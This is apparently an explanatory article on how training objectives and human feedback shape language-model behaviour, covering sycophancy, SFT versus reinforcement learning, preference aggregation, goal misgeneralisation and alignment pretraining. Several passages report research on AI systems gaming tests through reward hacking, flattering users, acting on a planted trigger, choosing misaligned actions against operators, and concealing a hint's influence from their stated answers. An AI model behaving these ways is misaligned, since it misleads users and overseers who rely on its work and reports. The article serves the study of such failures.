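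Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong answers from the model's internal states. Their method almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it in response to a trigger, but it did no better than chance on the errors that remained after ordinary RLHF.

### When preference training reduces falsehoods

Preference training often makes models more accurate, as it did for InstructGPT on summarisation and for GPT-4 on common misconceptions. In the experiment with tilted rewards, the reward did not favour agreement for 60–70% of prompts.

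Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects within a single system, Claude 2. When they used its reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a mistaken attribution of a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to give biased feedback on users' work and to repeat their mistakes. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed to it.

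They also had a model write deliberately sycophantic answers to the 266 misconceptions and used the reward model to choose the best of 4,096 attempts. This made the answers more truthful on average. On the hardest misconceptions, though, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge chose from the same attempts.

The reward model did better when the researchers began the conversation it scored with a request for truthful answers. Its parameters hadn't changed, so it could already tell true answers from false ones better than its ordinary scores suggested.

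## How much of a model's behaviour the objective explains

Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. A flaw observed after training on one objective may therefore come from an earlier objective or from the data. Comparing existing models rarely identifies the source, because models trained on different objectives usually also differ in data, size and architecture. FLAN and T0, for example, differed in architecture and prompts as well as in pretraining objective.

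### Experiments that hold other things fixed

In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of architecture and objective. They trained six models on the same 168 billion tokens with about the same computation, pairing each of three architectures with a next-token or masked-word objective. Straight after pretraining, an ordinary next-token model did best, averaging 44.2% on a broad set of benchmarks where guessing gives about 33%. After further training on T0's instruction data, a masked-word model did best.

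The comparison did not control for two differences between the models. The winning masked-word model had 11 billion parameters, while the ordinary next-token model had 4.8 billion. The masked-word loss was computed on only about 18% of the tokens, while the next-token loss was computed on all of them.

In a second, cleaner experiment, the researchers continued training one next-token model for another 51 billion tokens, either on the same objective or on predicting masked words. After identical instruction tuning, the masked-word version was clearly better. Letting the next-token version use words on both sides during instruction tuning made no meaningful difference, so the attention pattern at that stage doesn't explain the gap. These models are now of historical interest, but the results show that the best pretraining objective can depend on the training that follows.

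In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three very small GPT models on an artificial language. One learned to predict the next token, one learned from labels to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and one did both. The "feedback" in the title refers to these labels, not to RLHF.

The researchers measured the distance between every pair of items in each model, then correlated these distances between models. For the prediction and feedback models, the correlation was only about 0.08 in both hidden layers, even though the two models had the same architecture. The combined model produced grammatical new sentences 96% of the time and judged sentences with 97% accuracy. Its second layer correlated more strongly with the feedback model's (0.54) than with the prediction model's (0.27).

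Yang and colleagues also scanned the brains of 102 adults learning the language. The prediction model best matched the patterns that learners shared, while the feedback model was more useful for predicting who would do well a week later. The researchers point out that the models differed in their inputs and targets as well as their objectives, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the objective.

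### Four objectives for chess

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained chess models with 86 million parameters on six collections of games, written as lists of moves. They used four objectives. The first was ordinary next-token prediction. The second trained the model to spread its probability evenly over all the pieces that could move, and then over the squares each could reach. The other two added a loss for reading the position of every piece from the model's internal state.

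On ordinary games, the models trained on the three largest collections chose a legal move at least 99.7% of the time. To find the remaining gaps, the researchers had an opponent play White and always choose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. The table shows how often the opponent succeeded over 1,000 openings, including when the model wrongly declared the game over.

| Training games | Next token | All legal moves | Next token + board | All legal moves + board |
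|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 10 million random | 99.4% | 96.7% | 99.5% | 91.1% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 8 million with a strong chess engine | 64.4% | 98.5% | 66.1% | 99.0% |
| 16 million human games | 48.1% | 95.1% | 41.7% | 94.7% |

The effect of the objective depends on the data. Training on all legal moves instead of the next token nearly doubled the failure rate with 16 million human games, but slightly lowered it with 10 million random games. This is probably because the two objectives have similar ideal solutions on random games, where any legal move might come next, but very different ones on human games, where people avoid bad moves.

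The table makes training on all legal moves look worse than it was. On ordinary human games, the model trained this way chose legal moves slightly more often than the next-token model (99.98% compared with 99.85%). Against an opponent that moved at random, its games lasted 132 moves on average after the opening, compared with 50 for the next-token model. The next-token model had learned from people trying to win, so it probably finished its games sooner and had fewer chances to make an illegal move. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many models failed soon after passing that length, especially those trained on all legal moves.

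Some of the next-token model's success also came from playing in familiar positions. When the researchers started games with 60 random moves, a simpler version of the attack succeeded in 86% of games, up from about 38%.

The added board loss raised the accuracy of the board reading from 97% to almost 100% for the next-token model trained on human games. But it had little effect on how often models broke the rules. The gradients of the two losses were almost perpendicular in the final layer, which suggests that the model used separate information for reading the board and choosing a move. A model can therefore contain an accurate description of the board without using it to choose legal moves.

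About half of the failures by the next-token model trained on 10 million random games were false claims that the game had ended, rather than illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity found the same overall pattern with a Llama architecture. But their design doesn't fully separate the objective from the data. The models trained on all legal moves get their targets from software that knows the rules, so they receive information that the next-token models have to infer from the games.

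### Memorising and generalising

Supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model on answers written by someone else, while reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through a city. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". Other tests changed the city or the colour of the cards.

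| Task and change | Starting model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation as text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
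| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The scores for new directions are the share of individual steps that were correct. Both methods started from the same model and used equal computation in the tests with new rules. Reinforcement learning improved performance in every test, while supervised fine-tuning made it worse.

The reward did not directly favour this generalisation. Each prompt stated the value of the cards, but the value was always 10 in training, so a model could get the highest reward without using that information. The supervised loss had the same weakness. Reinforcement learning's advantage probably comes from how it changes the model, for example by preserving more of its existing ability to follow instructions.

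Part of the advantage on the card game came from retries. During reinforcement learning, software checked each answer, and the model could use the result to try again. Performance under the new card values rose by 6.0 percentage points with up to ten checks, but by only 0.5 points with one check and the same amount of computation.

Reinforcement learning also depended on supervised fine-tuning. Without it, the base model gave long, rambling answers that the software couldn't score, and every reinforcement learning run failed. Starting from a model with too much supervised fine-tuning didn't work either, because the model kept applying the old rule. On cards shown as images, supervised fine-tuning scored lower than reinforcement learning even under the training rule, so a failure to generalise doesn't fully explain its low score there.

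Later work emphasises the data more. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes closing the gap by filtering the examples used for supervised fine-tuning. It also cites evidence that relatively small models can learn to reason better by imitating a stronger model's answers than through reinforcement learning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* finds that supervised fine-tuning can outperform reinforcement learning when its data is well mixed. The title of Chu and colleagues' paper is therefore too general, although their results show a large difference between two common ways of training.

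### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

A model can also lose old abilities while learning a new task. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, even when both do equally well on the new task. It finds that forgetting depends on how far the model moves from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence on the new task.

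One of their tests used a small network that had to report whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. It could answer with any digit of the right kind, so many different solutions were equally correct. Suppose that, when shown a 4, the network initially answers "4" with a probability of 40%, each of the other even digits with 5%, and odd digits with 40% in total. Three ways of always giving an even answer would be:

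| Training target | New probabilities | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Reward any even digit equally | "4" 67%, other even digits 8% each | 0.51 |
| Imitate the label "4" | "4" 100% | 0.92 |
| Imitate the label "0" | "0" 100% | 3.00 |

The first solution keeps the relative probabilities of the even digits and only removes the odd ones. Reinforcement learning tends towards such solutions because it reinforces answers the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match the labels, even where they differ from those answers.

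Supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its labels were built to solve the task with as little KL divergence from the original model as possible. Forgetting therefore depends on how close the training answers are to the model's own, not on the loss itself. Reinforcement learning keeps them close automatically.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

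Reinforcement learning may not teach a model to solve new problems if it mostly reinforces answers the model already gives. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They measured pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given many attempts.

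An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| Model | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 1% | 1.5% | 96% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

After training, the model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer solve problem B. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning methods they tested mostly raised the probability of solutions the model could already produce, whereas imitating a stronger model could add new ones.

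*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) disputes this. Researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and they report that the trained model solved some problems on which the base model failed in every attempt. Studies that use short training runs may therefore underestimate what reinforcement learning can add.

Another reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), questions the measure because a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When the researchers counted only attempts in which the reasoning was also correct, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model. This result depends on a language model's judgements of the reasoning, and those judgements can be wrong.

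The difference between adding and revealing an ability is partly a matter of degree. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so in theory it can already produce any solution. But if a solution has a one-in-a-million chance, only about one in 60,000 sets of 16 attempts will include it, and training will almost never have anything to reinforce. Training on easier problems first might make the solution likely enough to be reinforced. A user would then see a new ability, even though the base model could in theory have produced the same text.

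Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, examined how the starting probabilities affect later reinforcement learning. They treated next-token prediction as a one-step task with a reward for the correct token. Ordinary cross-entropy corresponds to a reward of 1/π, where π is the probability the model gave that token, and a reward of zero for every other token. They changed the first reward to

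$$r=\left(\frac{1}{\pi}\right)^{(1-\pi)^{b}}$$

Setting *b* to 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. When the correct token has a probability of 50%, setting *b* to −0.25 makes the reward 14% larger, and setting it to 0.5 makes it 18% smaller. The larger reward produced more concentrated probabilities, and the smaller one kept them more spread out.

These changes had little effect on ordinary measures of pretraining. All versions reached similar perplexity, and after 500 billion tokens, the three 1-billion-parameter models averaged 31.4%, 31.6% and 31.1% across 19 benchmarks. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the concentrated version beat the spread-out one on average accuracy, majority voting and pass@64 in models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters.

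The spread-out models lost their variety early in training, and their answers became much shorter. More varied attempts may help reinforcement learning only if enough of them are plausible solutions. The study varied the probabilities over a narrow range and tested only mathematics after reinforcement learning, so it doesn't establish the best amount of variety for other tasks. But it shows that models with nearly the same pretraining loss can respond differently to the same later objective.

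### Convergence between models

The choice of objective may matter less as models improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose that capable models increasingly represent the world in the same way, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then checked whether both represented the same items as similar. Better language models matched the vision models more closely.

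One proposed reason why different models might learn similar representations is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on many tasks leaves fewer options. Another is that the ideal score in contrastive training depends on how often two things occur together, so if images and text reflect the same events, models of either could learn similar relationships.

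The measured agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the researchers left open whether this should count as strong. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores because of their size, and corrected for this. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still tended to agree on which items were close neighbours.

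Yang and colleagues' prediction and feedback models were tiny, and each learned one narrow task, so the low correlation between them doesn't refute the hypothesis. But models with similar representations can still behave differently. A base model and the chat model built from it share most of their knowledge, yet the base model may continue a question with more questions, while the chat model answers it.

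### What the training texts say about AI

The same objective can also produce different behaviour when the training texts change. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on how its pretraining texts describe AI systems. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same next-token loss but different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. They then gave the models scenarios with a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, meaning one that goes against what the people responsible for the system want.

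Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. We would expect both results from training on next-token prediction. If most stories about an AI system in some situation end with it deceiving its operators, deception is the likely continuation when a prompt puts the model in that role, just as "Sydney" is the likely continuation on the travel forum.

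The scenarios measured which action a model chose in writing, which may differ from what it would do when using real tools. The models were also small by current standards, and the added documents were written for the experiment. Post-training narrowed the differences between the models but did not remove them.

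## From human approval to human values

Even a reward model that predicted every rater's choice perfectly would not measure human values. Raters choose between particular answers, which shows only part of what they care about. The reward model then merges many people's choices into one score. Finally, the language model learns behaviour that earns a high score in training but may not be what people want in a new situation.

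### What a choice between answers leaves out

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or health. When a rater compares two answers, the data record her choice but not her reasons. She may prefer an answer with references because she wants to check the claims, or because she finds references impressive. Both reasons lead to the same choice when the references are real, but they would lead her to opposite choices if she learned that the references were invented. If a reward model is trained only on answers with real references, its training data contain no evidence about which reason to apply.

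A reward also puts all answers on a single scale, so for any two answers, either one is better or they are equally good. Tan and colleagues describe a choice that doesn't fit this scale, between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone facing this choice may be unable to say which option is better, but still not think the two are equally good.

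If the two options were equally good, an extra $100 for moving would settle the choice, but for someone torn between freedom and security it probably wouldn't. A single score for each option can't represent this, because if both score 5 and the money raises one to 5.1, that option has to be better.

In RLHF, developers usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than asking about their values. A rater can judge a phishing email to be well written without wanting anyone to send it. In a hypothetical case from Tan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories. A reward based on their enjoyment would ignore any legal or moral objections, including the users' own.

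Tan and colleagues argue that if raters apply criteria such as helpfulness, RLHF already trains a model to meet the standards of a role, which they think is a better aim than satisfying anyone's preferences. Preferences change as people learn, reflect or adapt to bad circumstances, so today's choices are a poor guide for a system that will assist someone for years. A good assistant would put a person's values above a passing request, admit when a choice is hard and refuse to harm others. For narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost, they accept that a single score can be good enough.

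The paper makes a philosophical argument and doesn't test whether a model trained this way would behave better. People also disagree about what a good assistant should do, so someone still has to combine their views.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. For the low-income minority, the information could decide whether they can afford college. The values in this table are invented:

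| Users | Share | Value of mentioning the grant | Value of other content |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| Low-income | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| Average | | 2 | 0.8 |

Mentioning the grant is better on average. But if all users pick the answer they prefer, the answer that leaves out the grant wins 80% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If the starting model mentioned the grant half the time, the ideal RLHF solution with a KL weight of 0.5 would leave it out 94% of the time.

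More comparisons would not help. If the information were worth only 2 to low-income students, its average value would fall to 0.4, below that of the other content, but every user would make the same choices as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only comparisons can always rank answers by their average value, even with unlimited data.

Comparisons can reveal how strong a preference is if people with weak preferences choose inconsistently. Suppose each user chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. If high-income users value the other content only 0.1 more than the grant, they choose it 52.5% of the time, and the grant wins 58% of all comparisons. If the difference is 1, they choose the other content 73% of the time, and the grant wins only 42%.

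Ranking answers by their average value across people isn't always the right goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to let the people with the most extreme preferences decide, as an average can. They also show that reward models rank answers by average value when the differences between people act like random noise that affects all answers in the same way.

### RLHF as a voting rule

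Siththaranjan and colleagues also worked out which ranking a reward model learns when people disagree. It ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting measure that here means the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. The result assumes unlimited data and that raters compare every pair equally often. At the lowest loss, the wins that the model predicts for answer *a* add up to its actual wins:

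$$\sum_{b\ne a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}=\sum_{b\ne a}P(a\succ b)$$

Here $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the rewards, and the equation leaves out a small correction that keeps the rewards finite. The left side is larger for answers with higher rewards, so the answer with more wins must have the higher reward.

Different voting rules can give different results from the same votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 people rank three options, A, B and C. Four rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

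| Rule | How it works here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place and one for each second: C has 25, B 24 and A 20 | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | C has the fewest first places and drops out, then A beats B by 12 to 11 | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | A beats B 12–11, B beats C 13–10 and C beats A 15–8, so the rule ignores the narrowest win, A over B | B, C, A |

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any rule for combining people's rankings must violate at least one of a few reasonable conditions, unless it lets one person decide everything. Developers must therefore choose which condition to give up. Those who use standard RLHF make that choice implicitly, through its loss function.

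Under the Borda count, adding a near-copy of an answer can change which answer gets the highest reward. This matters for chatbots, which often produce several nearly identical answers. Suppose 55% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, so A has the higher reward. Now add a slightly clumsier copy of B, which every rater ranks just below B. A still wins 55% of its comparisons. B beats A 45% of the time and always beats its copy, so it wins 72.5% of its comparisons on average and now has the highest reward, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B. The effect may be smaller in practice, because a real reward model is a neural network that compares a few answers per prompt.

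Asking raters for scores out of ten would reveal the strength of their preferences, but it would also reward exaggeration. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks an answer deserves 3 and two others give it 6, for an average of 5. By reporting 0, the first person lowers the average to 4, closer to the 3 they want. The median is 6 either way, so it can't be manipulated like this, but it also doesn't reflect how strongly the first person objects.

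Conitzer and colleagues propose making the aggregation explicit. A jury could rank the answers to each prompt, and a chosen voting rule could combine the rankings before the reward model trains on them. Alternatively, software could predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, and developers could decide openly how to weight those ratings. The paper doesn't test either proposal. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of later work, describes the task as finding fair principles for including people's different values.

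### Two criteria in one score

Merging different criteria causes a similar problem even when raters agree. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, half the comparisons are based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. A reward model trained on the whole dataset doesn't receive the rater's criterion as an input.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether this makes models easier to jailbreak, which means tricking them into giving harmful answers. They gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful, and counted how often the harmful answer scored higher. They also tried learning a range of scores for each answer and ranking answers by a score near the bottom of that range. An answer that is very helpful but also harmful has a wide range, so it ranks low.

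| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, cautious ranking | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness was safe but judged helpfulness no better than chance. Cautious ranking nearly halved the combined model's jailbreak rate and lowered its accuracy by 2 points. Without cautious ranking, the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on these rewards, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown. Cautious ranking could also penalise good answers that a few raters dislike for poor reasons.

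### The right reward and the wrong goal

A model can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which it has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end.

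The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The reward correctly described what they wanted, but it couldn't separate two behaviours that always went together in training:

| Behaviour | Reward with the coin at the end | Reward with the coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 10 | 10 |
| Go to the right-hand end | 10 | 0, unless the agent hits the coin by chance |

When two goals lead to the same behaviour in training, training does not favour either, so which one the model learns depends on its inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect models to favour goals that are simpler to learn or that provide more frequent feedback. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape.

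In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Both changes were to the training data, and the reward stayed the same. But the researchers knew which two features to separate, which a developer training a chatbot may not know.

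The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which the reward is a poor proxy for the intended goal. Language models can misgeneralise. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct option in the biased training questions was always A. The reward was accurate for every question, but the model learned to choose by position.

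*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions how far such results extend. It points out that many examples involve very simple systems, and that any current language model could explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake. The paper also describes a language model that was given the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. The model replied that it should not pursue this goal at all costs, and mentioned saving lives and preventing suffering.

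This is a good reason not to extrapolate directly from CoinRun to chatbots. But a model that can explain the right goal may still act on another one. In the experiment with answer positions, the option the model chose no longer followed from its written reasoning after training. The chess models described earlier could also represent the board accurately and still make illegal moves. None of these experiments shows a language model pursuing a wrong goal with catastrophic results, the outcome questioned in the sceptical paper.

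### Building preferences into pretraining

Developers could start teaching preferences during pretraining, before the model has learned to imitate text that people object to. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of doing this. Conditional training worked best overall. Software scores each sentence or line of code and puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it, and the model trains on both with the usual next-token loss. To generate text, it starts from the "good" marker.

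In the Australian example, suppose a fact-checker marks the six texts that say Canberra as good and the four that say Sydney as bad. The ideal model, still trained on all ten texts, then answers Canberra every time after a "good" marker. If the software checks only for rude language, it marks all ten texts as good, and the model still says Sydney 40% of the time.

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. A classifier gave an ordinary model's text an average toxicity score of 0.0141, and a conditionally trained model's text 0.0011. When the goal was to reduce leaks of personal information, conditional training scored 0.0013 if used from the start, 0.0018 if started halfway through, and 0.0023 if used only for the last tenth of training.

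The models trained this way were also harder to attack. When another language model searched for prompts that would make them reveal personal information, it needed ten rounds to extract as much as it got in one round from a model that had used the markers only late in training. But the amount revealed kept growing with every round. Conditional training also made models worse at writing working programs. The same kind of software scored the models in training and in testing, so the results show that the models' output scored well with the classifier, which may not mean that people would approve of it.

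Later work has tried to teach broader values in pretraining. Tice and colleagues added stories about well-behaved AI to the pretraining corpus, which reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Removing most text about AI helped less, reducing the rate to 31%. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these stories chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

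One result from Tice and colleagues doesn't fit the simple idea that models copy what they read. Adding stories about misaligned AI raised the rate to 51% before post-training, but after post-training the model trained on those stories did better than the ordinary one. They suggest that earlier exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) added short first-person reflections to about 10% of pretraining documents. A language model wrote the reflections by applying a written list of principles to the preceding text. They averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training data.

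The researchers compared models trained on the reflections throughout pretraining with models trained on the same reflections only near the end. Starting early made a 3-billion-parameter model follow the principles more closely and choose fewer risky actions in moral dilemmas that its training had not covered. Its advantage on the dilemmas was 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 for a smaller model trained on less text. Adding the reflections only near the end worked at least as well for resisting jailbreaks.

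Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got most of the benefit by adding their documents only in the last 10% of training. This may be because their documents showed AI systems making choices much like those in the test, while the reflections commented on ordinary documents, so the model had to generalise further. Like the scenarios, the dilemmas tested only written choices.

Reflections in pretraining also don't remove the need for suitable post-training. Minder and colleagues found that the benefits shrank when post-training used ordinary chatbot answers instead of answers written in the same voice as the reflections.

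### Written principles and AI feedback

Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced at Anthropic in 2022, replaces many human comparisons with judgements by a language model. As Conitzer and colleagues describe it, the model answers a prompt and then revises its answer several times, each time to fit a principle drawn from a written list called a constitution. The prompt and the final answer become training data.

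Another model then reads some of the principles and two answers to a prompt, and gives the probability that each answer is better. These probabilities train the reward model in place of people's choices, and the rest of the training can proceed as in RLHF.

People can read and dispute a list of principles, which is hard to do with thousands of separate comparisons. But somebody has to write the list, and Bai and colleagues said they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes. A later project, Collective Constitutional AI, sought public input on the principles.

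Principles can also conflict. An honest answer to a grieving user may be unkind, and the principles don't settle how to weigh honesty against kindness. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating the principles as voters that rank the answers, but the developer would again have to choose a voting rule. The judge's interpretation of a principle can also cause problems. For example, well-meant grading rules increased sycophancy in the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

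Deliberative alignment, developed by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, trains a model to reason about a written specification before it answers. A model that can work out how a rule applies may handle cases that no rater has judged. The method depends on the model's reasoning determining its answer. In an experiment by Young (2026), cited in the paper on answer positions, reasoning models received misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. A developer who reads only the answers would miss the hint's influence, and good reasoning about a rule is weak evidence that the model will follow it.

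### Automatic checkers and reward hacking

When software grades a program by running tests, flattery and a confident tone don't affect the score, but the tests cover only some of what the developer wants. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts any list, and the software tests it on three lists. A program that stores the three correct results passes every test and gets the same reward as one that can sort. If such programs are easier for the model to produce, reinforcement learning will make them more common.

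This is reward hacking, and it may affect a model's behaviour beyond the task in which the model learns it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compared training runs in which models learned to hack their reward with runs in which they didn't. Misaligned behaviour on other tests rose clearly around the time the hacking began, but did not rise in the runs without hacking. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) had already reported this kind of misalignment.

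One possible explanation is that a model has been trained on many texts in which people who cheat at one thing also lie about other things. Training that makes the model more likely to cheat could then make it more likely to behave like those people in other ways too. If so, the harm should shrink when the training prompt makes the same action acceptable.

*Shallow Beliefs* tested this remedy, called inoculation prompting, using training prompts that described hacking as consistent with good behaviour. The models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that never learned to.

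The paper also describes an attempt to teach the same idea by training a model on documents that said hacking was compatible with being aligned. The model stated this belief when asked, defended it in debate and described its own hacks more favourably, but it still became misaligned when it learned to hack. A model's stated values can therefore be a poor guide to how training will change its behaviour.

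Inoculation prompting also has limits. It doesn't stop the hacking, so a user may still receive a program that does nothing but pass the tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misalignment so that it appears only in certain contexts. A model could then do well on standard safety tests and still misbehave in those contexts. Better checkers address the cause more directly, but their designers have to anticipate the shortcuts a model might find.

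### Whether better training lasts

Casper and colleagues (2023) review the problems with RLHF. Developers can reduce some of these problems while still using RLHF, for example by recruiting more representative raters. Others require different information, because even a better reward model can't recover the strength of people's preferences from choices that don't reveal it.

According to *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), further training can also weaken the safety a model learned in post-training, even when the new data is harmless and unrelated. The paper cites recent studies in which models that learned safety during pretraining kept much more of it after further training. Because repeating such pretraining for every model is expensive, the paper proposes transferring the resulting safety from one model to others.

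*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for post-training. The researchers trained agents for safety, then for helpfulness, and measured how much of the safety gain remained. Suppose an agent trained only for helpfulness scores 40 on safety, one trained only for safety scores 80, and one trained for safety and then helpfulness scores 72. The third agent has kept 32 of the 40 points that safety training added, or 80%.

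In the researchers' experiments, the effects of safety training persisted through the later stage, which changed the agents much less than safety training had. They checked whether this was because the KL penalty held the agents close to their starting point. The penalty couldn't explain the result, since it had allowed a much larger change during safety training. How long safety lasts therefore seems to depend on the later training, so developers would need to test it again after each new stage.
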